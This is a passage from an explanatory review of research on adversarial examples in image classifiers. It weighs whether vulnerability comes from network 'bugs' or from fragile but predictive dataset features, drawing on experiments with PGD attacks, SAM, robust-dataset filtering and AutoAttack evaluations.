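The same method had mixed success with real images. Networks trained on noise with ℓ2 perturbations reached 27.9% accuracy on MNIST and 30.2% on Fashion-MNIST, but only 10.2% on CIFAR-10, which is chance level. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may be too unlike photographs for a network to learn anything from it that applies to them. Depth may also matter. In the second paper, they point out that their analysis covers only low-level features, in effect the pixels of the training images, whereas deep networks build more abstract features that attacks probably exploit too. The 43.7% on D_det came from a deep network trained with a fixed rule on ten classes, a case that neither theorem covers.

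## Are some adversarial examples simply bugs?

The perturbations in D_det came from ordinary PGD. Nakkiran's non-transferable examples came from a slightly altered attack, and they show that real image classifiers also have adversarial bugs. The share of a model's vulnerability that comes from these bugs matters a great deal here, because a better learner might remove them without a change to the objective.

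### Fooling one network and no others

When PGD pushes a picture of a dog towards "airplane", it may make the picture slightly bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky. Blueness is a real clue to the class, and Nakkiran wanted perturbations without such clues. He trained the network he meant to attack, a ResNet18, on CIFAR-10, and then trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starting points. He ran PGD to lower a loss with two parts:

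L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

The first part falls as the attacked network f moves towards the wrong class t, and the second falls as the ten other networks, f₁ to f₁₀, become more confident of the correct class y. Making the dog bluer lowers the first part but raises the second, so the attack has to find changes that only f responds to.

Nakkiran measured transfer to a fresh ResNet18 and also repeated the D_det experiment with both attacks.

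| | PGD, ℓ∞ | Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ2 | Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Transfers to a fresh network | 52.1% | 0.8% | 82.5% | 1.7% |
| New network's agreement with true test labels | 23.7% | 2.5% | 33.2% | 2.8% |
| New network's agreement with shifted test labels | 40.4% | 75.9% | 27.3% | 70.8% |

With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network mostly learned the visible rule, which left it below chance on the true labels.

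The second part of Nakkiran's loss makes this result a little harder to interpret. It rewards the attack for strengthening features of the original class, and under the fixed rule those features predict the assigned label. They could therefore have masked a weak signal from the target class. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of the experiment that avoids this problem by choosing the targets at random, so that features of the original class did not predict the label. The new network scored 11.3%, about the same as guessing, compared with 62.0% when the perturbations came from ordinary PGD. Nakkiran's perturbations therefore seem to contain almost nothing that helps a network classify new images.

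Engstrom and colleagues argue that if PGD leaked only a small amount of non-robust information, a network trained on D_det would still mostly follow the visible rule. Their network instead agreed more often with the true labels. In Nakkiran's ℓ∞ run, the network agreed with the visible rule more often than with the true labels, by 40.4% to 23.7%. He used a smaller network, a different norm and 10 attack steps instead of 100. Whether a network relies more on fragile features or visible shapes thus depends on the details of the attack. But 23.7% is still well above chance, so the PGD perturbations did contain useful features.

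### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also designed an artificial task to show that bugs can arise even when the data has no fragile features to exploit. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 picture and is either all white (every value is +1) or all black (every value is −1). Random noise shifts each value by up to 0.1, and one image in ten has the wrong label. A simple classifier can add the values and check the sign of the total. Every value in a white image is at least 0.9, so no attack with an ℓ∞ budget below 0.9 can change this classifier's answer.

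He then trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 was now enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

A rough calculation with a much simpler learner suggests why memorising a few labels does so much damage. About 500 of the white squares have the label "black", and only their noise distinguishes them from the other white squares. Suppose the learner adds up these 500 noise patterns. To score a new white square, it multiplies the square's noise by that sum, value by value, and adds up the products.

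- The noise has a variance of about 0.0033, so a memorised square's match with its own pattern contributes 3,072 × 0.0033 ≈ 10 to its score. The learner must therefore answer "black" at a score of around 10.
- The sum has a typical size of about 1.03 at each value. An attacker who moves every value by 0.01 in the direction of the sum's sign adds 3,072 × 0.01 × 1.03 ≈ 32.

The attack is a tenth the size of the natural noise, yet it moves an ordinary white square far past the point where the learner must output "black". This is the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, except that here the weights come from memorised noise. A ResNet18 is not linear, but to fit the wrong labels it too has to react strongly to tiny differences.

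This is a competence deficit because a perfect learner would not make the mistake. Images from D naturally contain noise of up to 0.1, so a white square perturbed by 0.01 is, apart from a few values at the edge of the range, another white square that D might produce. Nine in ten of those have the label "white", so the standard objective penalises the network's answer on the perturbed image. The network got it wrong because it overfitted to chance features of its 10,000 training examples. Attacks much larger than 0.1 are different because D contains no grey squares, so the objective does not depend on how a model labels them. The simple classifier withstands those attacks because of its design.

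More data would not help a learner that kept fitting every wrong label; it would have to stop memorising them. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves that, when some labels are wrong, any classifier that fits all of them has a large adversarial risk, whatever the distribution of inputs within a bounded region. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) found that, on a simplified task with handwritten digits, vulnerability grew with the amount of label noise and fell when training was stopped early. Real labelling mistakes may matter less than random ones, since natural label noise did less harm to robustness than uniformly random noise in the 2022 paper's experiments.

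Nakkiran claims that the squares have no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. He considers the definition that Ilyas and colleagues use unreasonable because under it every dataset has non-robust features. For any robust feature, there is another function that agrees with it on every image D can produce but changes sharply just outside that set. This function meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, though it reflects no weakness in the data. A definition that depended only on the geometry of the data would exclude it, but Nakkiran knew of no satisfactory one.

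### What the original authors had claimed

Engstrom and colleagues accepted both demonstrations and called the squares a "neat real-world demonstration" of how overfitting can produce adversarial examples. They listed "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they had never intended to make. They also denied claiming that adversarial examples are purely a result of the dataset, and noted that some architectures might be unable to learn its fragile features. Their thesis was that fixing a model's bugs will not make it robust, because the fragile features will still be there.

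Readers could easily have taken Ilyas and colleagues to mean more, both from their paper's title and from its description of adversarial vulnerability as "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features". But in a footnote to that argument, they cite Nakkiran's examples and allow for other causes. They argue there that the existence of useful non-robust features is enough to keep models vulnerable unless something explicitly discourages the models from using them.

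Nakkiran's examples are compatible with the narrower thesis, but the thesis doesn't specify what proportion of adversarial examples come from fragile features and what proportion come from bugs. It would still be true if an attacker could exploit fragile features on only one image in a hundred, and a model without bugs would then be robust on the other 99. Nakkiran's transfer figures can't be used to determine the proportions either, because he designed his attack to find bugs.

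### A score for telling the two apart

Crawford and colleagues looked at how often ordinary PGD finds bugs. They assume that networks trained from different random seeds end up relying on much the same features of the data. A perturbation that changes such a feature should then affect all of them, and one that exploits a quirk of a single network should not. They score each successful attack as follows:

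1. Train four more networks with the same architecture, data and training procedure as the attacked network, but different random seeds.
2. Average the class probabilities that the four networks give for the original image, and do the same for the adversarial example. Call the two averages P and Q.
3. Compute the Jensen–Shannon distance between P and Q, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.
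4. Divide it by the average distance between the ensemble's outputs for pairs of ordinary images from the same two classes.

The distance in step 3 compares P and Q with their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M) )

A cat image perturbed towards "deer" scores 1 if the perturbation changes the ensemble's answer as much as replacing a real cat with a real deer would. A score near 0 means the answer hardly changes, so the example counts as a bug.

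Crawford and colleagues count the attacks that score below 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. These limits are strict. Suppose there are only two classes, and the ensemble is 99% sure of every ordinary cat and deer. A perturbation that raises the probability of "deer" for a cat from 1% to 2% scores about 0.04. Raising it to 3% gives a score of about 0.06, and raising it to 10% gives about 0.19. So an example can score well above 0.05 while the ensemble is still 90% sure of the right answer. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between bugs and features.

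They also tested whether low-scoring examples still fool the network after the image is changed. During training, they had randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the images, which encourages a network to use features that survive such changes. When they applied the same changes to adversarial examples, those from ordinary PGD kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Those from Nakkiran's attack kept it only 3.9% of the time, and in 85.7% of cases the attacked network returned to the correct label. Nakkiran's examples depend on an exact arrangement of pixels, which fits the idea that they exploit accidents of one network.

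### What ordinary attacks find

The table gives results for ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 under a targeted PGD attack with 100 steps. The last two columns are for networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in a network's parameters.

| ℓ∞ budget | Standard training: robust accuracy | Standard training: successful attacks scoring below 0.05 | SAM: robust accuracy | SAM: successful attacks scoring below 0.05 |
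|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% | 79.1% | 9.2% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

With standard training, about half of the successful attacks at the smallest budget are bugs by this measure, and almost none are at 8/255. So an attack can find bugs without being designed to. The pattern was similar for a smaller network on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, where the share of bugs fell from 22.3% at 3/255 to 0.6% at 8/255.

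These percentages are shares of the successful attacks, and far more attacks succeed at larger budgets. The network classified 94.1% of unaltered images correctly. At 1/255 the attack therefore turned about 28 correct answers per 100 images into errors, of which about 14 were low-scoring. By the same arithmetic, there were about 29 low-scoring attacks per 100 images at 3/255 and 10 at 5/255, so the number of bugs PGD finds rises and then falls.

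Bugs still exist at 8/255. Any perturbation within a budget of 1/255 is also within a budget of 8/255, and Nakkiran's attack succeeded on 98.6% of images at the larger budget. PGD follows the gradient, and Crawford and colleagues suggest that predictive features strongly influence the gradient because they shape the loss throughout training. Their percentages therefore describe which weakness PGD exploits first, and are poor estimates of how many weaknesses of each type a network has.

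### Removing bugs without changing the features

SAM offers a way to see what happens when bugs become rarer. It looks for parameters w at which the loss stays low even after the worst small change v to the parameters:

minimise over w: E[ max over ‖v‖ < ρ of L(w + v, x, y) ]

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) resembles adversarial training, except that it perturbs the network's weights instead of the image. SAM never trains on perturbed images, so it doesn't directly reward the network for withstanding them. Researchers developed it to improve accuracy on new images, and *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) reports that it raises both ordinary and robust accuracy compared with standard training. Although SAM's formula differs from the standard loss, it is reasonable to treat it as a better way of learning the standard task.

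Crawford and colleagues tried it because the loss around adversarial bugs looked unusually sharp. When they moved a low-scoring example in random directions, its loss for the attacker's class rose steeply, but around high-scoring examples the loss curved about as gently as it did around ordinary images.

At a budget of 1/255, SAM cut the share of attacks that were low-scoring from 51.4% to 9.2% and raised robust accuracy by 12.6 percentage points. If the SAM network was also about 94% accurate on unaltered images, low-scoring attacks fell from about 14 per 100 images to between one and two, while other attacks stayed at 13 or 14. On that estimate, nearly all the extra robustness came from removing bugs.

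The 2024 paper instead concluded, from an analysis of simplified data, that SAM helps by leading networks to put more weight on robust features. If that were the main reason, an attacker should need a larger perturbation to change the features a SAM network uses. Crawford and colleagues measured this with an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation. They computed the attack's gradients on the ensemble, so that it would change features the networks shared, and checked whether it fooled the network under test.

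| Average smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that changes data features | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.013 | 0.021 |
| SAM | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| Adversarial training | 0.051 | 0.045 |

On CIFAR-10, SAM did not change the perturbation needed, whereas adversarial training roughly quadrupled it. This is good evidence against the 2024 explanation, at least for these networks. It also separates bugs from fragile features, two parts of vulnerability that robust accuracy combines. A smoother solution to the same task removed most of the bugs but left the features as fragile as before.

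### Errors that a whole family of networks shares

An important weakness of the score is that all the networks in the ensemble have the same architecture and training data as the attacked one. If that architecture leads every network to make the same mistake, the mistake will transfer to the whole ensemble and count as a feature of the data. Linearity could be a mistake of this kind.

Comparisons between architectures suggest that the concern is serious. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) tested convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, and vision transformers, which divide it into patches and learn how the patches relate. Adversarial examples generally transferred well within a family of models but poorly between families. The tests included Big Transfer models, which are convolutional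 networks first trained on a larger set of images. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), examples made for one Big Transfer model fooled a large vision transformer only 5.7% of the time. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) also found good transfer between models of similar structure and little from convolutional networks to transformers.

If Crawford and colleagues had attacked the Big Transfer model and used only copies of it in their ensemble, most of those examples might have scored as features. With transformers in the ensemble, most would probably have scored much lower.

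Poor transfer between families is hard to interpret, though. In the opposite direction, from the transformer to the Big Transfer model, 42.5% of the examples succeeded. Sharing a feature is mutual, so shared features alone cannot explain such a large asymmetry. How the attack works on each model must also matter. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) improved transfer from transformers by ignoring part of the gradient and changing only some of the patches at each step. Its examples transferred even between very different architectures, and the paper concludes that transformers and convolutional networks may extract more similar features than people suspect.

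The score can also misclassify a useful feature as a bug. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a hypothetical case in which two models each learn from a different half of the input features. Both could rely on useful patterns, but an attack on one would not affect the other. If random seeds led networks of the same design to learn different features, an ensemble would miss some of them. Crawford and colleagues cite earlier work in which convolutional networks with different seeds had very similar decision boundaries, so this is probably less of a problem for the networks they studied. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) found that, on handwritten digits, the size of the perturbation needed to fool a network varied less between five seeds than between images. However, two networks can be equally easy to fool and still have different weaknesses.

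Learning from relabelled images partly checks the score, because shared mistakes alone would not produce accuracy on ordinary photographs. Crawford and colleagues repeated the D_det experiment and obtained 33.4% accuracy. But the experiment tests thousands of perturbations together, so it cannot show that each high-scoring one contains useful information about the classes. Some may still exploit mistakes common to the architecture.

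### How much better learning could remove

The results with SAM suggest that better learning can remove much of the vulnerability to very small perturbations. But SAM made almost no difference at 8/255, the budget researchers most often use on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy was 0.6% with it and 0.7% without it. Even a network with no bugs would probably fail against most attacks of that size, since a perturbation of about 3.3/255 (0.013) is on average enough to change the features it uses.

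Some of what counts as features under the score may also be a competence deficit, if another architecture would avoid those mistakes. But other architectures have had their own vulnerabilities. Mahmood and colleagues tested vision transformers that had been pretrained on a larger set of images. The transformers classified up to 99.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 92.8% for a small convolutional network. Under the strongest attacks, with full access to the model, both kinds of model had a robust accuracy of 0%.

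## Does filtering the training data make a model robust?

SAM changes how a network learns from the same photographs. Ilyas and colleagues instead kept standard training and changed the photographs. If networks are vulnerable because fragile features predict the label, standard training on images in which those features don't predict it should produce a robust network.

This experiment keeps the same loss formula but changes the objective, because replacing D with another distribution changes which features lower the loss.

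### Rebuilding the photographs

Ilyas and colleagues wanted a distribution D_R in which a feature stays useful only if an adversarially trained network uses it:

E over D_R of [ y · f(x) ] = E over D of [ y · f(x) ] if the network uses f, and 0 otherwise

Nobody can switch single features of a photograph on and off, so they approximated this. The last step of a deep network is a linear classifier whose inputs are the output values of the layer before it, called the representation layer. They treated these values, written g(x), as the features that the network uses, and rebuilt CIFAR-10 as follows:

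1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image x with label y, draw another training image x₀ at random, without regard to y.
3. Change the pixels of x₀ by gradient descent until the network represents the result, x_r, much as it represents x. This means minimising ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂, which took 1,000 steps of length 0.1.
4. Store x_r with the label y.
5. Train a new network on these pairs in the standard way, then attack it on the ordinary test images.

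Suppose x shows a ship and x₀ shows a frog. The rebuilt image has the label "ship" and produces nearly the same representation as the ship. It may contain traces of the frog, but these do not predict the label, because the frog was chosen at random. The method assumes that step 3 leaves every feature of x₀ outside the representation layer unchanged.

As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a standard network in step 1. The resulting images mostly look like x₀, so a picture labelled "ship" still looks like a frog.

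| Training method and data | Unaltered test images | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Standard, control dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The control shows that rebuilding images does not make a network robust unless the features come from a robust source. New networks with a different architecture from the source gave the same results, so the images were not just encoding one network's weights. Starting from random noise instead of a photograph also worked, giving robust accuracy of 48.3% at a budget of 0.25 and 29.4% at 0.5.

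The control's 87.7% accuracy is weaker evidence that fragile features are useful. Its starting images are random, like the labels in D_rand, so slight traces of robust features could contribute to the accuracy in the way Goh described.

### "Also" or "mainly" a property of the dataset

Ilyas and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion in an appendix than in their introduction. In the introduction, they wrote that vulnerability is not necessarily tied to standard training but "is also a property of the dataset". In the appendix, they called it "mainly a property of the dataset".

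The paper's figures better support the claim that robustness also depends on the training data than the claim that it mainly does. Training on the robust dataset closed 56% of the robustness gap between standard and adversarial training at a perturbation budget of 0.25, but only 31% at 0.5. It also reduced accuracy on unaltered images more than adversarial training did.

A network trained on a robust dataset, when attacked at a budget of 0.25, classified 77.3% of its own training images correctly, 62.5% of new images rebuilt in the same way, and 48.3% of ordinary test images. About half of the drop from 77.3% to 48.3% occurs because the network fails to generalise from its 50,000 rebuilt training images to new ones of the same kind. This half looks like a lack of competence at the new objective, which more data might reduce. The other half occurs because rebuilt images differ from ordinary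 photographs.

### Was the robustness real?

If the loss is almost flat around an image, PGD has no gradient to follow and may miss a damaging perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues tried up to 2,500 steps of PGD and a second loss function, and accuracy never dropped by more than two percentage points, but both attacks rely on gradients and so may miss the same perturbations.

In *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022) built robust datasets by adjusting the training images to lower the loss on attacked images. They did this with kernel regression, which computes predictions directly from the training images and, with a suitable kernel, describes an infinitely wide network. On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the adjusted images raised robust accuracy from 0.07% to 42.94% and lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. However, the trained models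 had vanishing gradients, and they failed against attacks that did not depend on those gradients.

Tsilivis and colleagues then examined networks trained on the robust dataset of Ilyas and colleagues. These networks also had vanishing gradients, and they failed against adaptive attacks once the perturbations were large enough.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues repeated the test with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. Robust accuracy was 18.9% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 12.4% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They concluded that the dataset had given "a false sense of robustness".

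Most of the drop from 48.2% to 12.4% probably comes from the larger budgets. At the same ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Ilyas and colleagues had already reported 21.9%, only three points above the AutoAttack figure. In the ℓ∞ test, Li and colleagues found 14.4% with PGD and 12.4% with AutoAttack. If vanishing gradients had produced most of the apparent robustness, PGD would have fooled the model much less often than AutoAttack did.

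### Comparing the budgets

Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε produces a change with an ℓ2 size of ε·√3,072, or about 55.4 times ε. A budget of 8/255 per value therefore allows an ℓ2 change of up to about 1.74, roughly seven times the smaller budget that Ilyas and colleagues used.

The table orders the results by this size and includes a replication by Crawford and colleagues. All the networks had standard training on a robust version of CIFAR-10.

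| Attack and budget | Largest possible ℓ2 size | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ2 0.25 | 0.25 | 48.2% | Ilyas and colleagues |
| PGD, ℓ2 0.5 | 0.50 | 21.9% | Ilyas and colleagues |
| AutoAttack, ℓ2 0.5 | 0.50 | 18.9% | Li and colleagues |
| Targeted PGD, ℓ∞ 3/255 | 0.65 | 42.2% | Crawford and colleagues |
| AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 0.87 | 12.4% | Li and colleagues |
| Targeted PGD, ℓ∞ 5/255 | 1.09 | 9.3% | Crawford and colleagues |
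| Targeted PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 1.74 | 2.0% | Crawford and colleagues |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Each group built its dataset from its own adversarially trained network. Crawford and colleagues also used a targeted attack, whereas AutoAttack succeeds with any wrong answer. This difference probably explains some of the 42.2%. The second column gives only the maximum size of the change, not how it is spread over the pixels.

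Even so, the results are fairly consistent. Standard training on a robust dataset gives real protection against very small perturbations, but almost none at 8/255.

### How much depends on the learner

Tsilivis and colleagues reached a harsher verdict than the AutoAttack figures suggest, and Li and colleagues attribute this partly to data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly flipping and shifting images during training. Tsilivis and colleagues had not used it. Li and colleagues therefore trained networks on the same robust dataset with and without it:

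| Augmentation | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, ℓ2 0.5 | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 8.2% | 4.3% |
| Flips | 79.8% | 14.2% | 8.5% |
| Crops | 80.3% | 18.8% | 12.5% |
| Flips and crops | 81.8% | 19.5% | 12.4% |

Training with flips and crops, which involve no adversarial perturbations, raised ordinary accuracy by four points but more than doubled robust accuracy. A large part of the vulnerability left after filtering therefore depends on how well the network learns from the filtered images, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that vulnerability is "mainly a property of the dataset".

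Li and colleagues also trained networks on robust datasets without labels, using three kinds of self-supervised learning. In contrastive learning, a network learns to match altered copies of the same picture. In masked image modelling, it fills in hidden patches, and in diffusion, it removes added noise. The researchers then trained a linear classifier, with labels, on each network's representation. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, all three were at most slightly robust, and contrastive learning scored 0.23%.

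This result is weaker evidence about the original claim than Li and colleagues suggest. The robust dataset breaks the link between fragile features and the label, but leaves fragile patterns from x₀ in the images. Those patterns are of little use to a network trained with labels, but they may be very useful to one that has to fill in missing patches or recognise a copy of the same picture. Also, the datasets in this test came from a source trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and a network trained on one of them with labels reached only 3.5%, so the other methods had little robustness to lose.

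### The return of fragile features

Adversarial bugs could explain why filtering produces much less robustness than adversarial training, since removing features from the data might not fix quirks of the trained network. Crawford and colleagues tested this explanation with their score, which measures how much a perturbation changes the outputs of separately trained networks.

Their network trained on a robust dataset classified 84.5% of unaltered images correctly, close to the 87.8% of their adversarially trained network. Under attack it was much less accurate than the adversarially trained network, scoring 42.2% compared with 83.2% at 3/255, and 2.0% compared with 61.6% at 8/255. A network trained on a control dataset also scored 2.0% at 8/255.

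If bugs were responsible, most successful attacks should have had low scores. At 3/255, 27.8% scored below 0.05, but at 8/255, where the two networks were almost 60 points apart, only 6.4% did. Most attacks at 8/255 changed features that other networks trained on the same data also used. Crawford and colleagues concluded that fragile features had re-emerged during training on the filtered images.

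To check this, they rebuilt the photographs again, using the network trained on the robust dataset as the source. If that network used robust features, the new images should have looked like the objects named by their labels. Instead, they mostly looked like their random starting images, as they do when the source is a standard network.

This evidence is only suggestive, because Crawford and colleagues compared the images by eye. The network also can't have gone back entirely to ordinary fragile features, because it scored 42.2% at 3/255, whereas their standard network scored 3.7%. Its features were probably robust enough to survive small perturbations but too fragile for larger ones.

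Crawford and colleagues argue that the features a network learns depend on how it processes the images as well as on the dataset. On this view, no filter can guarantee robustness as long as the filtered images still allow a fragile solution.

### Robust features with fragile parts

A model trained on filtered images can still learn fragile features if the robust features left in the images are made of fragile ones. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) distinguished fragile features that respond to small parts of a meaningful pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose, from those that respond to unrelated artefacts of the dataset. An attacker can alter the nose texture with a tiny perturbation, but a filter that removed the texture would also remove part of the dog.

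A signal spread across an image can be robust as a whole even when each part of it is fragile. For example, suppose an object covers 100 patches of an image, and each patch contains a signal of +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. The attacker can change the image by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm.

- A model that uses a single patch is easy to fool, because a change of 0.2 reverses its signal.
- A model that adds up all 100 patches gets a total of 10. The attacker can lower this by at most 0.5 × √100 = 5, so the answer stays the same.
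- With k patches, the total is 0.1·k and the attacker can remove 0.5·√k. The model is robust only if k is greater than 25.

All these models classify the unaltered images perfectly. A dataset that contains the whole object also contains its patches, so filtering can't force the learner to use more than 25 of them.

Springer and colleagues tested for such overlap by combining two of the earlier methods. They trained networks to rely on fragile features, using their own versions of D_rand and D_det, then tested them on images rebuilt from an adversarially trained network, in which only robust features should predict the label. If fragile and robust features were separate, the networks trained on D_rand should have done no better than guessing, and those trained on D_det, whose labels follow a fixed rule, should have done worse.

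| Training labels | Ordinary test images | Rebuilt, source budget 0.25 | Rebuilt, source budget 0.5 | Rebuilt, source budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 46.8% | 22.1% | 23.4% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10, fixed rule | 21.9% | 12.8% | 14.3% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet-9, random | 49.2% | 24.6% | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet-9, fixed rule | 38.3% | 21.8% | 24.4% | 23.7% |

ImageNet-9 has the same nine classes as restricted ImageNet, but smaller images. Random guessing gives 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on ImageNet-9, so every figure is above chance. The fixed-rule results matter most because leakage of robust features would lower them. They are convincing on ImageNet-9, where they are about twice chance, but on CIFAR-10 they are only three or four points above chance.

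The rebuilt images might also contain fragile features unrelated to the robust ones. The adversarially trained source model is not perfectly robust, so matching its representation could add such features. If it does, the results would be weaker evidence about the structure of photographs, but they would still be evidence against the filter, because images meant to contain only robust features would also contain fragile ones.

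Transfer between networks gives some independent support to the idea that fragile features are often parts of robust ones. Springer and colleagues made targeted adversarial examples on networks with different amounts of adversarial training and tested them on standard networks of other architectures. Examples made on a standard network mostly failed, while those made on a network trained against a tiny ℓ2 budget of about 1/16 succeeded far more often. Standard networks therefore seem to share many of the patterns that slightly robust networks use, as they would if the idea were right.

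Entanglement also makes lack of competence a more plausible explanation. In the toy example, all the models tie because each patch is perfectly reliable. If every patch were noisy, a model that added up all 100 would be both the most accurate and the most robust, so the standard objective would favour it. A network might still learn to use only a few patches. Springer and colleagues point to earlier work on gradient starvation, in which a network that has learned some highly predictive features receives too little gradient to learn the rest. If that is the cause, a better learner would find the robust solution without any change to the objective.

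### When filtering can work

Filtering the training data is enough to make a model robust if the fragile and robust features are completely separate. *Towards Robust Dataset Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) proved this for a simple artificial task in which the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label with probability p, and many weak features each have an average of only μ times the label, with a variance of 1.

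With p = 0.97, 10,000 weak features and μ = 0.04, the best linear classifier is more than 99% accurate. It relies mainly on the weak features, because their average is very informative. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.08 can reverse the weak features' correlation with the label, which brings accuracy below 0.2%. If someone sets the weak features to a constant in the training data, the same learning method produces a classifier that uses only the strong feature. This classifier is 97% accurate, and an attacker who can change each feature by less than 1 can't lower that.

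Photographs have no separate column of weak features to overwrite, so Wu and colleagues optimised the training images directly. They repeatedly updated a network on the current training images, attacked it on the original photographs, and changed the training images to lower its loss under attack. On CIFAR-10, networks trained in the standard way on the modified images reached 59.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 they reached 54.7%, compared with 6.3% for networks trained on the original images.

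Wu and colleagues compare the 59.5% with 48.2% for the older robust dataset. Ilyas and colleagues obtained the same 48.2% with PGD, so the comparison probably mixes two attacks and may understate the improvement. Because AutoAttack does not depend on gradients alone, the result is good evidence that standard training on a suitable dataset can produce some real robustness, although the budgets are small. The method can also add helpful patterns as well as remove fragile ones, so its success does not show that the fragile features in ordinary photographs caused the vulnerability.

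The weaker claim of Ilyas and colleagues, that a network's robustness depends partly on which features predict the label in its training data, therefore still holds. But vulnerability is not mainly a property of the dataset, because augmentation had a large effect on robustness and filtering gave almost no protection against perturbations of 8/255.

The robustness that filtering did produce fits the specification reading better than the competence reading, because the researchers could not build any of these datasets from the photographs and labels alone. Ilyas and colleagues needed an adversarially trained network, and Tsilivis and colleagues and Wu and colleagues ran attacks while they adjusted the images. In each case, the researchers had to specify which perturbations a model should ignore, and models learned some of that information through standard training on the rebuilt images.

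## Are the hidden features genuine properties of the world?

The standard objective rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whatever produced it. A faint pattern in photographs of cats may come from the cats themselves, in which case a network that uses it has learned something about cats that people don't know. It may instead come from the camera or from the way the network processes images, and test accuracy can be the same in all three cases.

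"Genuine" has at least three meanings here, and a hypothetical example shows how they differ. Two hospitals supply all the chest X-rays in a dataset. One of them treats most of the pneumonia patients, and its scanner leaves a faint grain in every image it takes.

- **Predictive on new images from the same source.** The grain passes. The test X-rays come from the same two scanners, so a network that looks for the grain does well on them.
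- **Useful for other tasks or other kinds of training.** The grain fails. It is no help in outlining a lung or finding a fracture.
- **Predictive when conditions change.** The grain fails again, as soon as the hospital buys a new scanner.

A faint texture that infection causes in lung tissue might pass all three tests. The relabelling experiments by Ilyas and colleagues address only the first, apart from a check on CIFAR-10.1, a dataset designed to resemble CIFAR-10 closely.

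### Faint patterns in ordinary photographs

In D_det, an attack added the patterns to the images and made these patterns stronger than they are in nature. Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) used no attack in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, and still found predictive patterns that people can barely see. An image can be split into low frequencies, which carry broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies, which carry fine detail. They removed one or the other from ImageNet photographs, then trained and tested networks on what was left.

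The pictures were almost invisible to people when only the highest frequencies were left, and the researchers had to amplify them for display. Networks still classified more than 50% of them correctly, on a task with 1,000 classes. When only the lowest frequencies were left, the pictures looked like blobs of colour, and networks classified more than 30% correctly.

So photographs contain faint patterns that, at their natural strength, predict what is in them. The experiment doesn't show whether a network trained on whole photographs relies on these patterns, or whether attackers exploit them. Attackers do exploit other patterns. Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations for a standard network were spread across all frequencies, and they argue that this is why defences that remove fine detail, such as JPEG compression, have failed.

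They also offer a simple explanation of why networks are fragile: "there is no reason for them to be robust". On this view, adversarial examples are one case of a much broader failing, which is that networks rely on superficial correlations, and an attacker just looks for the worst possible change in conditions.

Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the high-frequency result as a complement to their own, and agreed that small perturbations are only a few of the changes a model should withstand. But they objected to the suggestion that everyone already knew the explanation, replying that most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a defect that would disappear as models improved. The two sides disagree about the history of the field, but their explanations are similar, since both attribute the sensitivity to what training rewards.

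### Robust features can be superficial too

If robust features were genuine properties of the world and fragile features were superficial, adversarial training should help whenever conditions change. Yin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, each at five levels of severity. They also tested a network trained with AutoAugment, a varied set of image transformations selected to raise ordinary accuracy.

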